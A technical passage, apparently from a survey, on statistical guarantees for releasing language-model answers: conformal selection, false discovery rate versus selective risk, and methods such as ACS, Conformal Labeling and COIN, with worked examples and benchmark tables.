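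Suppose a batch of 500 contains 200 answers with π = 0.99 and 100 each with π = 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40. Releasing the first group builds up an allowance of 18. Releasing the second group uses 5 of it, and the remaining 13 covers 43 answers from the third. The system then releases 343 answers, about 309 of them right. If it skipped the second group and used the whole allowance on the third, it could release 60 of those answers, for a total of 260, of which about 234 would be right.

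In general, an answer with π below 1 − α contributes π/(1 − α − π) right answers per unit of allowance, a ratio that rises with π. The system should therefore release answers in order from most to least likely to be right. Jin and Candès reach the same conclusion from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, under which the most powerful test at a given error level rejects where the likelihood ratio is highest. They recommend training the score to predict π. Since only the order matters, an overconfident score works as well as a calibrated one if it ranks the answers correctly.

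### Two different ceilings

The language model's accuracy and the quality of the ranking both limit how many answers can be released, but in different ways. For example, suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, with a 5% error target and a very large calibration set.

- The first model gets 900 right, but its score is unrelated to whether an answer is right. About 10% of the answers above any cutoff are wrong, so the system releases nothing.
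- The second model gets only 600 right, but its 520 highest-scoring answers include just 20 wrong ones. That is an error rate of 3.8%, so the system can release all 520.

A better score could raise the first model's total to 900 right answers, whereas no score can get more than 600 from the second.

If the second model had a perfect score, the procedure would release its 600 right answers and then about 31 wrong ones, because it releases as many answers as the target allows. A developer with a very good score should therefore set a stricter target.

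*Model-agnostic Selective Labeling with Provable Statistical Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), another version of the Conformal Labeling paper, reports a real case of the same contrast. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Instruct got 8.2% of the problems wrong and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B got 7.0% wrong. The score was the average probability the model gave to each successive piece of its solution. At a 5% error target, power was 86.7% for the Qwen model and 8.3% for the slightly more accurate DeepSeek model.

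The version discussed earlier reports a power of 47.8% for the DeepSeek model on the same benchmark, using a score based on the least certain passages. The choice of score may explain much of that gap, although the overall error rate also differed slightly. In another comparison, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a 7% target, the average-probability score gave a power of over 50%, while asking the model to state its confidence gave about 25%.

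### Why graded answers can't simply do double duty

Bai and Jin (2024), in *Optimized Conformal Selection*, simulated the trade-off between training and calibration data with 500 graded units, using 25%, 50% or 75% of them for training. The best split varied across settings, so a developer can't easily know it in advance.

Using the same graded answers to train the classifier and to compute p-values can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose 19 of 99 graded answers are wrong, and a flexible classifier memorises which ones and gives each of them a score of zero. Every new answer with a score above zero then gets a p-value of 1/100. If nearly all of the new answers score above zero, the system releases nearly the whole batch, and about a fifth of the released answers are wrong. The scores are no longer exchangeable, because the classifier was trained on the grades of the old answers but not the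 new ones.

Choosing the best of several ready-made scores can also push the FDR above its target. Suppose the model is wrong half the time and a score is useless. Whenever the system releases anything, half of it is wrong on average, so keeping the FDR at or below 10% means releasing something in at most 20% of draws. Now suppose the developer tries ten such scores and keeps the one that lets the system release the most answers. If each score independently leads to a release in 20% of draws, at least one does so in 89% of draws, and the FDR rises to about 45%.

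Bai and Jin call this the greedy approach. It far exceeded the FDR target in their simulations and their tests on drug discovery and X-ray reports. A developer can restore the guarantee by using a third set of graded answers to choose the score, but this leaves fewer for training and calibration.

### Changing the ranking during selection

Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, found a way to move calibration answers into training once the procedure has finished with them. Their method, adaptive conformal selection (ACS), treats selection as a screening process. It puts the calibration answers and the new answers into one pool and removes them one at a time, starting with the least promising. After each removal, it applies the usual FDR estimate to the new answers that remain:

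estimated FDR = m/(n + 1) × (1 + wrong calibration answers left) / (new answers left).

The process stops as soon as this estimate is within the target, and the system releases the new answers still in the pool. With a fixed ranking, the result is the same as in ordinary conformal selection. ACS also lets the analyst, who may be a person or a program, change the ranking after every removal. At each step the analyst may see:

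- every answer already removed, whether it was a calibration answer or a new one, and its grade if it was a calibration answer;
- all the acceptable calibration answers, with their grades;
- the features of every answer still in the pool;
- how many wrong calibration answers and how many new answers remain.

The analyst must not know which of the remaining answers are wrong calibration answers and which are new.

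The proof tracks the number of wrong new answers remaining divided by one plus the number of wrong calibration answers remaining. Suppose 12 wrong new answers and nine wrong calibration answers remain, so the ratio is 12/10 = 1.2. If the analyst removes a wrong answer, it is a new one with probability 12/21, which lowers the ratio to 1.1, and a calibration answer with probability 9/21, which raises it to 1.33. The expected ratio is still 1.2. The analyst can't change these probabilities, because wrong answers from the two groups are exchangeable and nothing the analyst can see distinguishes them.

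Removing an acceptable answer leaves the ratio unchanged, and once no wrong calibration answers remain, the ratio cannot rise. So no ranking strategy or stopping rule based on the visible information can, on average, raise the ratio above its starting value, which averages at most m/(n + 1). When the process stops, the false discovery proportion equals the estimated FDR times (n + 1)/m times this ratio. Since the estimate is at most α, averaging gives an FDR of at most α.

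In the language-model tests, ACS retrained its classifier after every 20 removals, adding the calibration answers removed so far to the training data. It could also switch between types of classifier. In one variant, people graded the new answers that ACS had removed, and ACS trained on those grades too. The guarantee still holds for this variant, but people have to grade the answers while the selection is running.

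Gui and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-13B-chat on CoQA, and the X-ray report model from the Conformal Alignment experiments. They used batches of 1,000 and 100, 500 or 1,000 graded examples. Over 200 repetitions, ACS kept the FDR within the target and had higher power than ordinary conformal selection. The gain was largest with 100 graded examples and a classifier that needs a lot of data. Using grades for the removed answers raised power further.

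The comparison probably overstates the advantage of ACS. Both methods started with a classifier trained on only 10% of the graded examples, which is ten examples when there are 100, and only ACS could add more. Conformal Alignment had recommended training on 30% to 50%, based on its tests, and ordinary selection might have come closer to ACS with that split. ACS also retrains on the answers that looked least promising, which may do little to help the classifier detect confident mistakes.

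### Treating new answers as wrong

Bai and Jin's method, optimised conformal selection, can avoid the split. It adds all the new answers to the training data and labels them "wrong". It scores each answer, graded or new, with a classifier trained on all the others. It then computes p-values and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure as usual.

If a new answer is wrong, its assumed label is correct and training treats it exactly like a wrong calibration answer, so the scores remain exchangeable. If the new answer is acceptable, its assumed label is false, but exchangeability is not needed because releasing the answer is not an error. The proof for the clipped score relies on the same asymmetry.

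In large samples, the false labels don't change how the classifier ranks answers, because they only multiply every estimated probability by n/(n + m), where n is the number of graded answers and m the number of new ones. With 400 graded and 100 new answers, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.72 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.40. In small samples, the false labels can make the ranking less accurate. Bai and Jin offer a variant that adds only one new answer at a time, but in the example above it would need 40,100 training runs instead of 500.

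With 200 calibration examples and 500 new ones, the standard version took a few minutes using random forests on ordinary processors.

The same principle makes it safe to choose among several scores. For each new answer, the method treats that answer as one more wrong calibration answer, finds the score that would release the most answers, and uses it to compute the new answer's p-value. Swapping the new answer with a wrong calibration answer would not change the choice of score, so the p-value stays valid. Different answers may use different scores, and a final pruning step removes some answers to keep the FDR within the target. In large samples and under mild conditions, the method matches the power of the best single score.

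Bai and Jin tested training without a split on X-ray reports, with 400 graded examples and batches of 100. Ordinary conformal selection used 250 of the graded examples for training and 150 for calibration. Training on all 400 gave clearly higher power with logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. Choosing among classifiers as well slightly reduced power, which Bai and Jin attribute to all three already being close to the best available.

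They also report that ACS can have lower power on their problems. But ACS can use new grades while it runs and can serve other aims, such as variety among the released items.

### Is the p-value itself too cautious?

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power*, propose a method that ranks answers by their estimated odds of being wrong instead of using p-values. It finds the loosest cutoff that keeps the share of wrong answers among the passing calibration answers within the target, then applies that cutoff to the new answers.

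Qin and colleagues argue that conformal p-values are too large because the procedure substitutes the cutoff c for the missing grade. With the clipped score, however, this substitution does not raise a wrong answer's p-value, which is the same as if the true grade were used. Jin and Candès applied the clipped score to continuous outcomes in their simulations, although Qin and colleagues say it does not readily extend to them.

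The proposal can still help when a score ranks units by predicted outcome instead of by probability of success. Suppose success means an outcome above zero. One compound has a predicted outcome of 1 with a standard deviation of 5, and another has 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are normal, the first has a 58% chance of success and the second is almost certain to succeed, yet ranking by predicted outcome puts the first one higher. A classifier trained to predict whether a language model's answer is right already estimates the probability of success, so the proposal has no such mistake to correct.

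The method's guarantee is also weaker, because it controls the FDR only as the calibration set grows while the batch size stays fixed. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, the score is unrelated to correctness, and there are 99 calibration answers. The highest-scoring calibration answer is right 80% of the time. When it is right, the estimated error rate at its score is 0/1, so the method can release every new answer that scores higher, whatever the target. In a batch of 500, that is about five answers, and a fifth of them are wrong on average. Qin and colleagues suggest adding 0.5 or 1 to the count of wrong calibration answers. Adding 1 gives the rule that SCOPE uses for model judges, but the error rate under that rule can also exceed the target.

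Huang and colleagues attribute the caution to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead. Conformal Labeling computes a p-value for each new answer by ranking it among only the K wrong answers of the n in the calibration set. Applying the procedure directly to these p-values holds the FDR to α times the share of answers that are wrong, which is stricter than the target α when some answers are correct. The method therefore divides α by (K + 1)/(n + 1), its estimate of that share.

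With 19 wrong answers among 99, the estimate is 0.20 and the target rises from 10% to 50%. The kth smallest p-value, p′, must then satisfy p′ ≤ 0.5k/m. Multiplying both sides by 0.20 gives p ≤ 0.1k/m, where p is the ordinary conformal p-value. The estimate cancels in the same way for any K and n, so Conformal Labeling and conformal selection release the same answers when they use the same score and treat ties the same way.

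The proof by Huang and colleagues does give a second route to the guarantee. Suppose the questions are independent and the model is wrong with probability r. If the batch contains m₀ wrong answers, the FDR given K and m₀ is at most

(m₀/m) × α(n + 1)/(K + 1).

The first factor has mean r, and (n + 1)/(K + 1) has mean [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ⁺¹]/r by a short binomial calculation. Since K and m₀ are independent, the FDR is at most α[1 − (1 − r)ⁿ⁺¹]. The bracketed term is the probability that at least one of n + 1 answers is wrong, so the bound is almost exactly α unless mistakes are very rare.

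The experiments compare the calibration-based correction with two older ones, Storey-BH and Quantile-BH, which estimate the share of wrong answers from the p-values of the new batch. The table gives power at a 10% target. MMLU-Redux contains academic questions, Zebra-Logic logic puzzles, and ImageNet labelled photographs.

| Task | Model | Wrong overall | Conformal Labeling | Storey-BH | Quantile-BH | No correction |
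|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 20.2% | 67.6% | 50.5% | 36.7% | 5.5% |
| Zebra-Logic | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 20.9% | 72.7% | 71.2% | 50.4% | 4.7% |
| MedMCQA | Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 49.8% | 34.9% | 31.3% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 26.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% | 71.8% | 46.9% |

The FDR was within the target in every case. Without correction, it was only 1.9% on MMLU-Redux, close to the 2.0% that the theory allows. The older corrections probably lose power because some right answers have large p-values and look like wrong ones, inflating the estimated error rate. Graded answers avoid this problem.

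Huang and colleagues also tried a heuristic search for a cutoff, which doesn't guarantee FDR control. On MATH-500 with the DeepSeek model and a 5% target, it released 10.6% of the answers, compared with 8.4% for Conformal Labeling, but its FDR was 29.8%.

On Zebra-Logic at the same 5% target, Conformal Labeling released 63.7% of the answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which got 11% of the puzzles wrong. The DeepSeek model solved more than two thirds of the puzzles, but Conformal Labeling released only 0.02% of its answers, or about one for every ten batches of 450. The FDR for the DeepSeek model was 4.8%, which met the target almost entirely because most batches had no released answers and so counted as having no errors.

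## False discovery rate and the risk of a single released answer

On the Zebra-Logic puzzles, Conformal Labeling released only about nine of the DeepSeek model's answers per 100 batches, with an FDR of 4.8%. A batch's false discovery proportion can't exceed the number of wrong answers released in it, so an FDR of 4.8% implies at least 4.8 wrong answers per 100 batches, or roughly half of those released. The system met its 5% target, but a person who relied on a released answer was about as likely to get a wrong answer as a right one.

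The FDR target differs from the person's experience because the FDR is an average over all batches, most of which were empty (no answers were released). Other measures average over non-empty batches, over released answers or over all questions.

### Four measures of error

Let R be the number of answers the system releases from a batch of m questions, and W the number of released answers that are wrong. Suppose m is 500 and four outcomes are equally likely. In two of them the system releases nothing, in one it releases 10 answers, 2 of them wrong, and in one it releases 200 answers, 8 of them wrong.

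| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| FDR | E[W / max(R, 1)] | (0 + 0 + 20% + 4%)/4 = 6% |
| Positive FDR | E[W/R, given R > 0] | (20% + 4%)/2 = 12% |
| Selective risk (marginal FDR) | E[W] / E[R] | 10/210 = 4.8% |
| Probability of being released and wrong | E[W] / m | 10/2,000 = 0.5% |

*The Positive False Discovery Rate* (Storey, 2003) compared the first three measures and named the positive FDR. The FDR equals the positive FDR times the probability that the system releases anything, here 12% × 0.5 = 6%. Bai and Jin extend the last measure to graded harm and call it the marginal deployment risk.

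Since R is never larger than m, the probability that an answer is both released and wrong never exceeds the FDR. The FDR never exceeds the positive FDR. Selective risk can be higher or lower than the FDR.

### How the FDR and selective risk come apart

A system that releases nothing in 90% of batches and a single wrong answer in the other 10% has an FDR of 10%. Its selective risk is 100%, because every answer it releases is wrong.

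Suppose a system releases one wrong answer in each of half its batches and 99 right answers in each of the rest. Its FDR is 50%, because the false discovery proportion is 100% in half of the batches and 0% in the others. Its selective risk is only 1%, because one released answer in 100 is wrong.

The FDR gives every batch the same weight, whereas selective risk weights each batch by the number of answers released. Writing W as R times the false discovery proportion (FDP) gives the exact difference:

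selective risk = FDR + Cov(R, FDP) / E[R].

Selective risk is higher than the FDR if large releases tend to contain a larger share of errors, and lower if they tend to contain a smaller share.

Conformal selection can make selective risk higher or lower than the FDR. If the calibration set contains, by chance, few high-scoring wrong answers, the cutoff is too low. The system then releases more answers than it should, and a larger share of them are wrong, which raises selective risk above the FDR. Selective risk can fall below the FDR when a developer handles several subjects, each with its own calibration set. If the system releases 500 answers in an easy subject with 2% wrong, and 50 in a hard subject with 10% wrong, the FDR averages 6% but selective risk is 15/550, or 2.7%.

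The published results for Conformal Labeling allow a rough estimate of selective risk. On MATH-500 with a 5% FDR target, the DeepSeek model got 93.8% of the problems right, and the system released 47.8% of those right answers, or 44.8% of the batch. It released 47.6% of the batch in total, so about 2.8% of the batch was released and wrong. Selective risk was therefore about 2.8/47.6, or 5.9%, which is above the 5% target even though the FDR was 4.8%. It is also close to the model's 6.2% error rate without selection.

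On the medical questions in MedMCQA, the same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives a selective risk of about 10%, almost equal to the FDR of 9.9%. The score was informative there, and the system probably released many answers in nearly every batch.

### A batch of one

A chat user usually asks one question and waits for the answer, so the batch has a size of one. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then releases the answer if its p-value is at or below α. The false discovery proportion is 1 if the answer is both released and wrong, and 0 otherwise. The FDR is therefore the probability of being released and wrong, and the positive FDR is the same as selective risk. The two quantities are related by

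selective risk = FDR / probability of release.

Suppose a model is wrong 40% of the time, its confidence score is unrelated to whether the answer is right, and the calibration set is very large. An answer in the top quarter of scores has a p-value of at most 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. With a 10% target, the system releases that top quarter, and 40% of the released answers are wrong. The FDR is 25% × 40% = 10%, which equals the target.

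A stricter target doesn't help in this case. The system releases one answer in eight at a 5% target and one in 40 at 1%, but 40% of the released answers are wrong at either target.

A good score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, the system releases all the right answers, which are 60% of the total, and then releases wrong answers until they reach 10% of the total. One in seven released answers, or about 14%, is then wrong.

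Splitting a batch into single questions therefore weakens the protection. With the useless score and a very large calibration set, conformal selection applied to 500 questions together would release nothing about 75% of the time, and usually only one or two answers otherwise. Applied to the same questions one at a time, it would release about 125 answers, 50 of them wrong. In a batch of 500, an answer with a p-value of exactly 0.10 can pass at a 10% target only if the system releases all 500 answers. In a batch of one, the answer always gets this loosest cutoff because it is the whole batch.

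### Why no rule can guarantee selective risk

No rule can keep selective risk below a limit for every model and every score, and a very small example suggests why.

Suppose there are two calibration answers and one new answer, the target is 50%, the model is wrong 90% of the time, and the score is again useless. The new answer's p-value is 1/3 if no wrong calibration answer scores higher, and at least 2/3 otherwise, so the system releases the new answer only in the first case.

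The new answer is equally likely to rank first, second or third of the three. If it ranks first, the system always releases it. If it ranks second, the system releases it only when the answer above it is right, which has probability 0.1. If it ranks third, the system releases it only when both answers above it are right, which has probability 0.01. The probability of release is (1 + 0.1 + 0.01)/3 = 0.37.

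The new answer's grade is independent of whether the answer is released, so the selective risk, which is the probability that a released answer is wrong, is 90%. The FDR is still below the 50% target because the answer is released with probability only 0.37, which gives an FDR of 0.37 × 0.9 = 0.333.

The same reasoning applies to any rule that uses a finite number of graded answers:

1. Suppose the rule sometimes releases an answer for some combination of questions, model and score.
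2. Keep the questions and scores as they are, but imagine that a biased coin decides every grade, making each answer wrong with probability q, independently of everything else.
3. If q is below 1, every possible pattern of calibration grades still has some chance of occurring. The pattern that led to a release can therefore occur again, and the rule still releases sometimes.
4. The new answer's grade is independent of everything the rule can use, so a released answer is wrong with probability q.

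Since q can be as close to 1 as we like, no limit below 100% holds for every distribution unless the rule never releases an answer.

More calibration data makes these bad releases rarer but does not lower their error rate. For example, an extremely cautious rule might release an answer only if all 1,000 calibration answers are right. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, this happens with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷. Selective risk is still 20%, because it is measured only over released answers, however rare they are. The FDR can be controlled because it also depends on how often the rule releases an answer.

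The argument goes back to Benjamini and Hochberg, who considered E[W]/E[R] as an alternative to the FDR. They noted that the ratio is always 1 when every null hypothesis is true, so no procedure can hold it below a target. In selection, a rule could avoid this case by releasing nothing whenever all the calibration answers are wrong, but this no longer works if q is set slightly below 1.

Benjamini and Hochberg also mentioned two possible fixes. One, which they called "somewhat artificial", adds 1 to the denominator. The other divides E[W] by the average size of a non-empty release. This gives selective risk multiplied by the probability of releasing anything, so empty batches lower it, just as they lower the FDR. Gui and colleagues cite the impossibility when explaining how their FDR target differs from the selective risk used in earlier work.

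A recent theorem appears to contradict it. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) say in *LEC* that their rule keeps selective risk at or below α for any exchangeable data. The rule uses the lowest confidence threshold at which the number of accepted calibration answers that are wrong, plus one, is at most α times the number accepted. SCOPE uses the same condition for model judges.

With two calibration answers and a 50% target, the condition holds only if both are correct, and the rule then accepts every new answer. In the example above, both are correct 1% of the time, and the accepted answer is then wrong with probability 0.9. The theorem is therefore false as stated. Its proof treats the new answer as interchangeable with the calibration answers even after those answers have set the cutoff. In the experiments, the error rate among accepted answers stayed below the target, which the impossibility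 argument doesn't rule out when scores are informative and calibration sets are large.

Wang and colleagues borrowed the proof step from conformal risk control, a method for choosing a setting that keeps an expected loss within a limit. The step is valid when moving the setting in one direction can never increase the loss. Selective risk lacks this property, because a stricter cutoff might remove mostly right answers and so raise the risk. Angelopoulos (2026) warns in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the original method "can fail arbitrarily badly" without this property.

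Approximate guarantees are possible, but they weaken when releases are rare. Angelopoulos rewrites the goal as keeping

P(released and wrong) − α × P(released)

at or below zero, and shows that it exceeds zero by at most an error term, β. For general losses and a finite list of possible settings, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that the excess is at most of order √(log g / n), where g is the number of settings and n the number of calibration examples. Such an excess shrinks as the calibration set grows.

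Dividing by the probability of release turns this into a bound on selective risk of α + β/P(released). If β is 1%, the bound is two percentage points above α when the system releases half of its answers, but 50 points above when it releases 2%. Angelopoulos's corollary for selective classification leaves out this division, so its stated guarantee is stronger than the proof supports.

### The case for selective risk

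Selective risk still matters, even though the impossibility argument shows that it is hard to guarantee. A user who has received an answer already knows that the system released it, so the chance that the system might have stayed silent doesn't help them if the answer is wrong.

Storey made a similar case for the positive FDR. He argued that if every null hypothesis is true, every discovery is false, so a sensible error rate should equal 1. He added that researchers are not interested in cases where no test is significant. The FDR can be 10% even if the model gets every answer wrong, but a reader could easily think it means that nine in ten released answers are right.

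Storey says that mistaking the FDR for the positive FDR has affected published work. He cites a 1998 paper by Weller and colleagues whose results could be very misleading to readers who make this mistake.

Storey accepted that no one can guarantee a limit on the positive FDR set in advance. He proposed fixing the cutoff instead and estimating the error rate above it. For the cutoff of 0.83 in the earlier example, the estimate is about 13%. This estimate is more useful to a chat user than the p-value of 0.09, but it could be too low.

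Selective risk is also an average over all released answers, so an answer that barely clears the cutoff can be much riskier than that average. Storey discussed the same issue for studies that test thousands of genes. A researcher can report the probability that a particular gene is a false discovery, or the error rate among all genes with evidence at least as strong. He considered both valuable but preferred the error rate if only one could be reported, because it accounts for the number of tests. That reason matters less for a chat user with a single answer, who would usually want to know the chance that it is wrong. That chance is harder to estimate reliably because few calibration answers have nearly the same score.

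Selective risk can also hide errors concentrated in a few batches. A system that is equally likely to release one wrong answer or 99 right ones has a selective risk of 1% but an FDR of 50%. If each batch goes to a different research team, the FDR describes the teams' experience better, because on average half of them receive a shortlist with nothing useful on it.

### When the measures agree

With a fixed cutoff and independent questions, every released answer has the same probability of being wrong, regardless of how many others the system releases. Storey proved that the positive FDR and selective risk then both equal this probability at any batch size. The FDR is lower because it counts batches with no released answers as zero.

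Suppose 1% of answers score above the cutoff and 10% of those are wrong.

| Batch size | Chance of releasing anything | FDR | Positive FDR and selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 6.3% | 10% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 9.9% | 10% |

By 500 questions, empty batches are so rare that all three measures nearly agree.

Dependence between questions slows this down. Storey simulated tests in groups of ten, with varying correlation within each group. For one fixed cutoff, the probability that a selected test was a false discovery (the selective risk) was 13.7% in every version of the simulation, because correlation doesn't change the expected numbers of errors and selections.

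With 100 tests, however, the positive FDR fell from 14.2% (within simulation error of 13.7%) when the tests were independent to 4.1% when they were perfectly correlated within each group. Under perfect correlation, false discoveries came in clusters, so a few batches had many errors and most had none. With 5,000 tests, the positive FDR was 13.2% even under perfect correlation.

Something similar could happen if a batch contains many versions of the same question. The model may repeat the same mistake with the same confidence, and the system would then release or withhold all those answers together. A batch of 500 questions in 50 such groups would behave more like a batch of 50.

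Bai and Jin say that the FDR approaches selective risk as the batch grows. Because conformal selection does not use a fixed cutoff, this also requires the cutoff to stabilize, which takes a large calibration set.

The example with two calibration answers shows what happens otherwise, if the batch grows without limit and everything else stays the same. To meet the 50% target, the system must release at least two thirds of the batch, and no wrong calibration answer can score above the cutoff. Each calibration answer must therefore be either right (probability 0.1) or wrong with a score in the lowest third (probability 0.3). Both answers meet this condition with probability 0.4² = 0.16.

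The system then releases a very large number of answers in 16% of draws, and 90% of those answers are wrong. The FDR is 14.4%, but the selective risk is 90%.

As the calibration set and the batch grow, the cutoff settles at a fixed value if the score can pick out a sizeable group of answers with an error rate below α. Empty releases then become very rare, and the share of wrong answers among those released hardly varies between batches. Under the conditions of the large-sample result that Gui and colleagues use, the FDR, the positive FDR and selective risk all approach α, unless the model's overall error rate is already below α.

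The probability that an answer is both released and wrong approaches the target false discovery rate, α, times the share of the batch released. With a 10% target and 40% of the answers released, it is about 4%.

### Matching the measure to the task

The FDR suits bulk screening, where one organisation pays for the follow-up on a whole shortlist. Jin and Candès argue that counting errors is reasonable when each selected candidate costs about the same to investigate, as with interviews for job applicants or laboratory tests for compounds. An empty shortlist wastes no follow-up money, so it makes sense to count its false discovery proportion as zero. Screening batches are also often large, which brings the FDR close to selective risk if the calibration set is large too.

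Anyone who reports an FDR for such a system should also report how often it releases nothing, so that readers can work out the positive FDR.

Controlling the probability that an answer is both released and wrong is suitable when there is a fixed limit on the number of wrong answers. For example, if a support team receives 1,000 questions a day and can correct 20 wrong answers, the system can release every answer with a p-value of at most 0.02. The expected number of wrong releases is then at most 20 a day. This doesn't require the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and a p-value of 0.02 is possible with only 49 calibration answers.

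Bai and Jin point out that such a budget allows the same number of errors even when the system releases fewer answers. For example, 20 wrong answers meet the budget whether the system releases 800 answers or 25. The budget protects the team that corrects the mistakes but may do very little to protect the people who receive the answers.

For a chat user, selective risk is the most relevant of the four measures. FDR control on single questions limits only the probability that an answer is both released and wrong, so a developer who advertises "at most 10% wrong" on that basis could badly mislead users. A promise about selective risk has to allow for some chance of failure. For example, *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) limits selective risk with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data. It also requires a minimum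 release rate and declares the target infeasible if no cutoff qualifies.

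## Methods that bound the error rate of accepted answers directly

To make a guarantee about selective risk, a developer can choose a confidence cutoff before any new question arrives and release every answer that scores at or above it. If the questions are independent, the selective risk is the same at any batch size. Its value is unknown, but the developer can use graded answers to compute an upper bound that is likely to hold.

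*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) developed this approach for classifiers. The user sets a target error rate and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then searches a labelled sample for a suitable cutoff and returns it with an upper bound on the selective risk. Selective Generation and several newer methods for language models bound the risk in a similar way.

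### The evidence needed for one cutoff

Suppose the cutoff is 0.8, and the target error rate and δ are both 5%. A developer who finds 59 independent calibration answers above the cutoff, all correct, can certify it, meaning they can state with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 5%. If the error rate were above 5%, the probability that all 59 would be correct would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. With 58 answers, the bound is 5.1%, which exceeds δ. One wrong answer raises the requirement to 93 answers, and two raise it to 124.

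This calculation uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, the same binomial upper bound as Selective Generation. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2k) to the observed error rate, where k is the number of calibration answers above the cutoff. The Hoeffding bound is never lower than the Clopper-Pearson bound, and it is much higher when mistakes are rare. Certifying a 5% error rate with the Hoeffding bound takes 600 answers without a mistake.

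*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies both bounds to language-model answers. It guarantees that the selective risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data. If 1,000 teams each graded their own sample and followed a valid procedure with δ = 5%, at most about 50 would get a cutoff whose true error rate exceeds the target, and the rest would get a cutoff that meets the target or no cutoff at all. The teams that exceed the target might have an error rate of 6% or 30%, and they could not tell this from their data.

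FDR control averages over calibration draws, so draws with low error rates can offset draws with high ones. The 1 − δ guarantee doesn't allow this offsetting, which is one reason it requires more evidence. The impossibility argument doesn't apply to the 1 − δ guarantee, because a useless score can still lead to releases in a fraction δ of draws.

### Why a search needs a correction

Developers rarely know the right cutoff beforehand. They would like to try many and keep the lowest one that passes, but each extra try raises the chance that a cutoff passes by luck.

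Suppose the score is unrelated to correctness and the model is wrong slightly more than 5% of the time, so no cutoff keeps the error rate within 5%. A developer goes down the ranked calibration answers and keeps any cutoff whose Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate, at δ = 5%, is at most 5%.

- The first 59 answers are all right in about 4.9% of draws.
- In another 2.6%, one of the first 59 is wrong but there is no second mistake among the first 93.
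- In a further 1.8%, the search fails at both of those points but finds only two mistakes among the first 124.

The developer has certified an unsafe cutoff in 9.3% of draws, almost twice the intended 5%, and the rate keeps rising further down the list.

The simplest remedy is the union bound. The chance that at least one of several bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. If the developer fixes K cutoffs in advance and computes each bound with failure probability δ/K, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. This is the Bonferroni correction again, applied to cutoffs instead of answers.

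A binary search like Geifman and El-Yaniv's keeps K small, since ten steps are enough to search 1,000 cutoffs. The grades determine which cutoff the search tries next, which does no harm if the error rate never falls as the cutoff is lowered. Otherwise, K has to count every cutoff the search might have reached.

The correction is practical when there are few candidate rules. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 23 rules in a method called PriceCheck, which decides whether to release a mathematics answer by checking it in other ways, such as having a model solve the problem again. They fixed the rules before calibration and tested each at δ/23. For their target error rate of 1.5%, a rule needs at least 406 calibration answers without a mistake, compared with 199 if they had tested only one rule.

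Lee and colleagues used 2,326 answers to the MATH-500 problems, of which 4.3% were wrong. The chosen rules released 76.1% of the answers on average, and the test error rate stayed below 1.5% in all 15 splits of the data. The answers weren't independent, because five versions of one model had attempted the same 500 problems. To examine this, they counted each problem only once, which gave wider bounds.

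### Testing cutoffs in a fixed order

A fixed-sequence test lets the developer try many cutoffs without dividing δ among them. The developer orders the cutoffs before looking at the grades, usually from strictest to loosest, and tests each in turn at the full δ. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last cutoff that passed.

This is valid because the procedure can't certify any unsafe cutoff without certifying the first unsafe one in the sequence, which it does with probability at most δ. The position of that cutoff depends on the true error rates and not on the calibration sample. The argument works even if the error rate goes up and down along the sequence.

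The test is weakest at the first cutoffs, because few calibration answers score above them. At a 5% target, a cutoff with fewer than 59 answers above it cannot pass, so the test may stop immediately even when later cutoffs are safe.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared both corrections in *I-CALM*, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. The model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. If it first abstained, they asked for its best guess, so every question had an answer to release or withhold. They calibrated on about 2,850 questions, a fifth of the total, and tested on the rest.

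One procedure computed Clopper-Pearson bounds for 101 evenly spaced cutoffs, each at δ/101. The other ran fixed-sequence tests from ten starting points, each at δ/10, so that a failed test near the top would not end the whole search. The table shows the share of answers released at a 20% target and, in brackets, the share of released answers that were wrong. The three prompts build on each other.

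| Prompt | 101 separate bounds | Ten sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a reward for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones | 20% (13%) | 23% (15%) |
| Adds a reward for abstaining | 25% (17%) | 27% (18%) |
| Adds principles such as telling the truth | 16% (14%) | none |

The ten sequences released slightly more answers with the first two prompts. With the third prompt, they certified no cutoff, probably because none of them started at one that could pass. The separate bounds had certified a confidence cutoff of 0.94 for that prompt.

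Neither procedure certified a 10% error rate with any prompt. Zong and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set and the Bonferroni correction. But the less strict ten-sequence procedure also failed, and with the first prompt, even the most confident fifth of the answers contained 13% errors. The model's stated confidence may not identify a large enough group of answers with an error rate well below 10%.

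### How COIN and CIC handle the search

Wang and colleagues say that COIN needs no Bonferroni correction. Their formula accepts a cutoff only if the bound is within the target at that cutoff and every stricter one, which resembles a fixed-sequence test. But the strictest cutoff has only one calibration answer above it, and even if that answer is right, the 95% confidence upper bound on the error rate is 95%. Unless many answers tie for the top score, the formula as printed accepts no cutoff at a practical target, so no answers are released.

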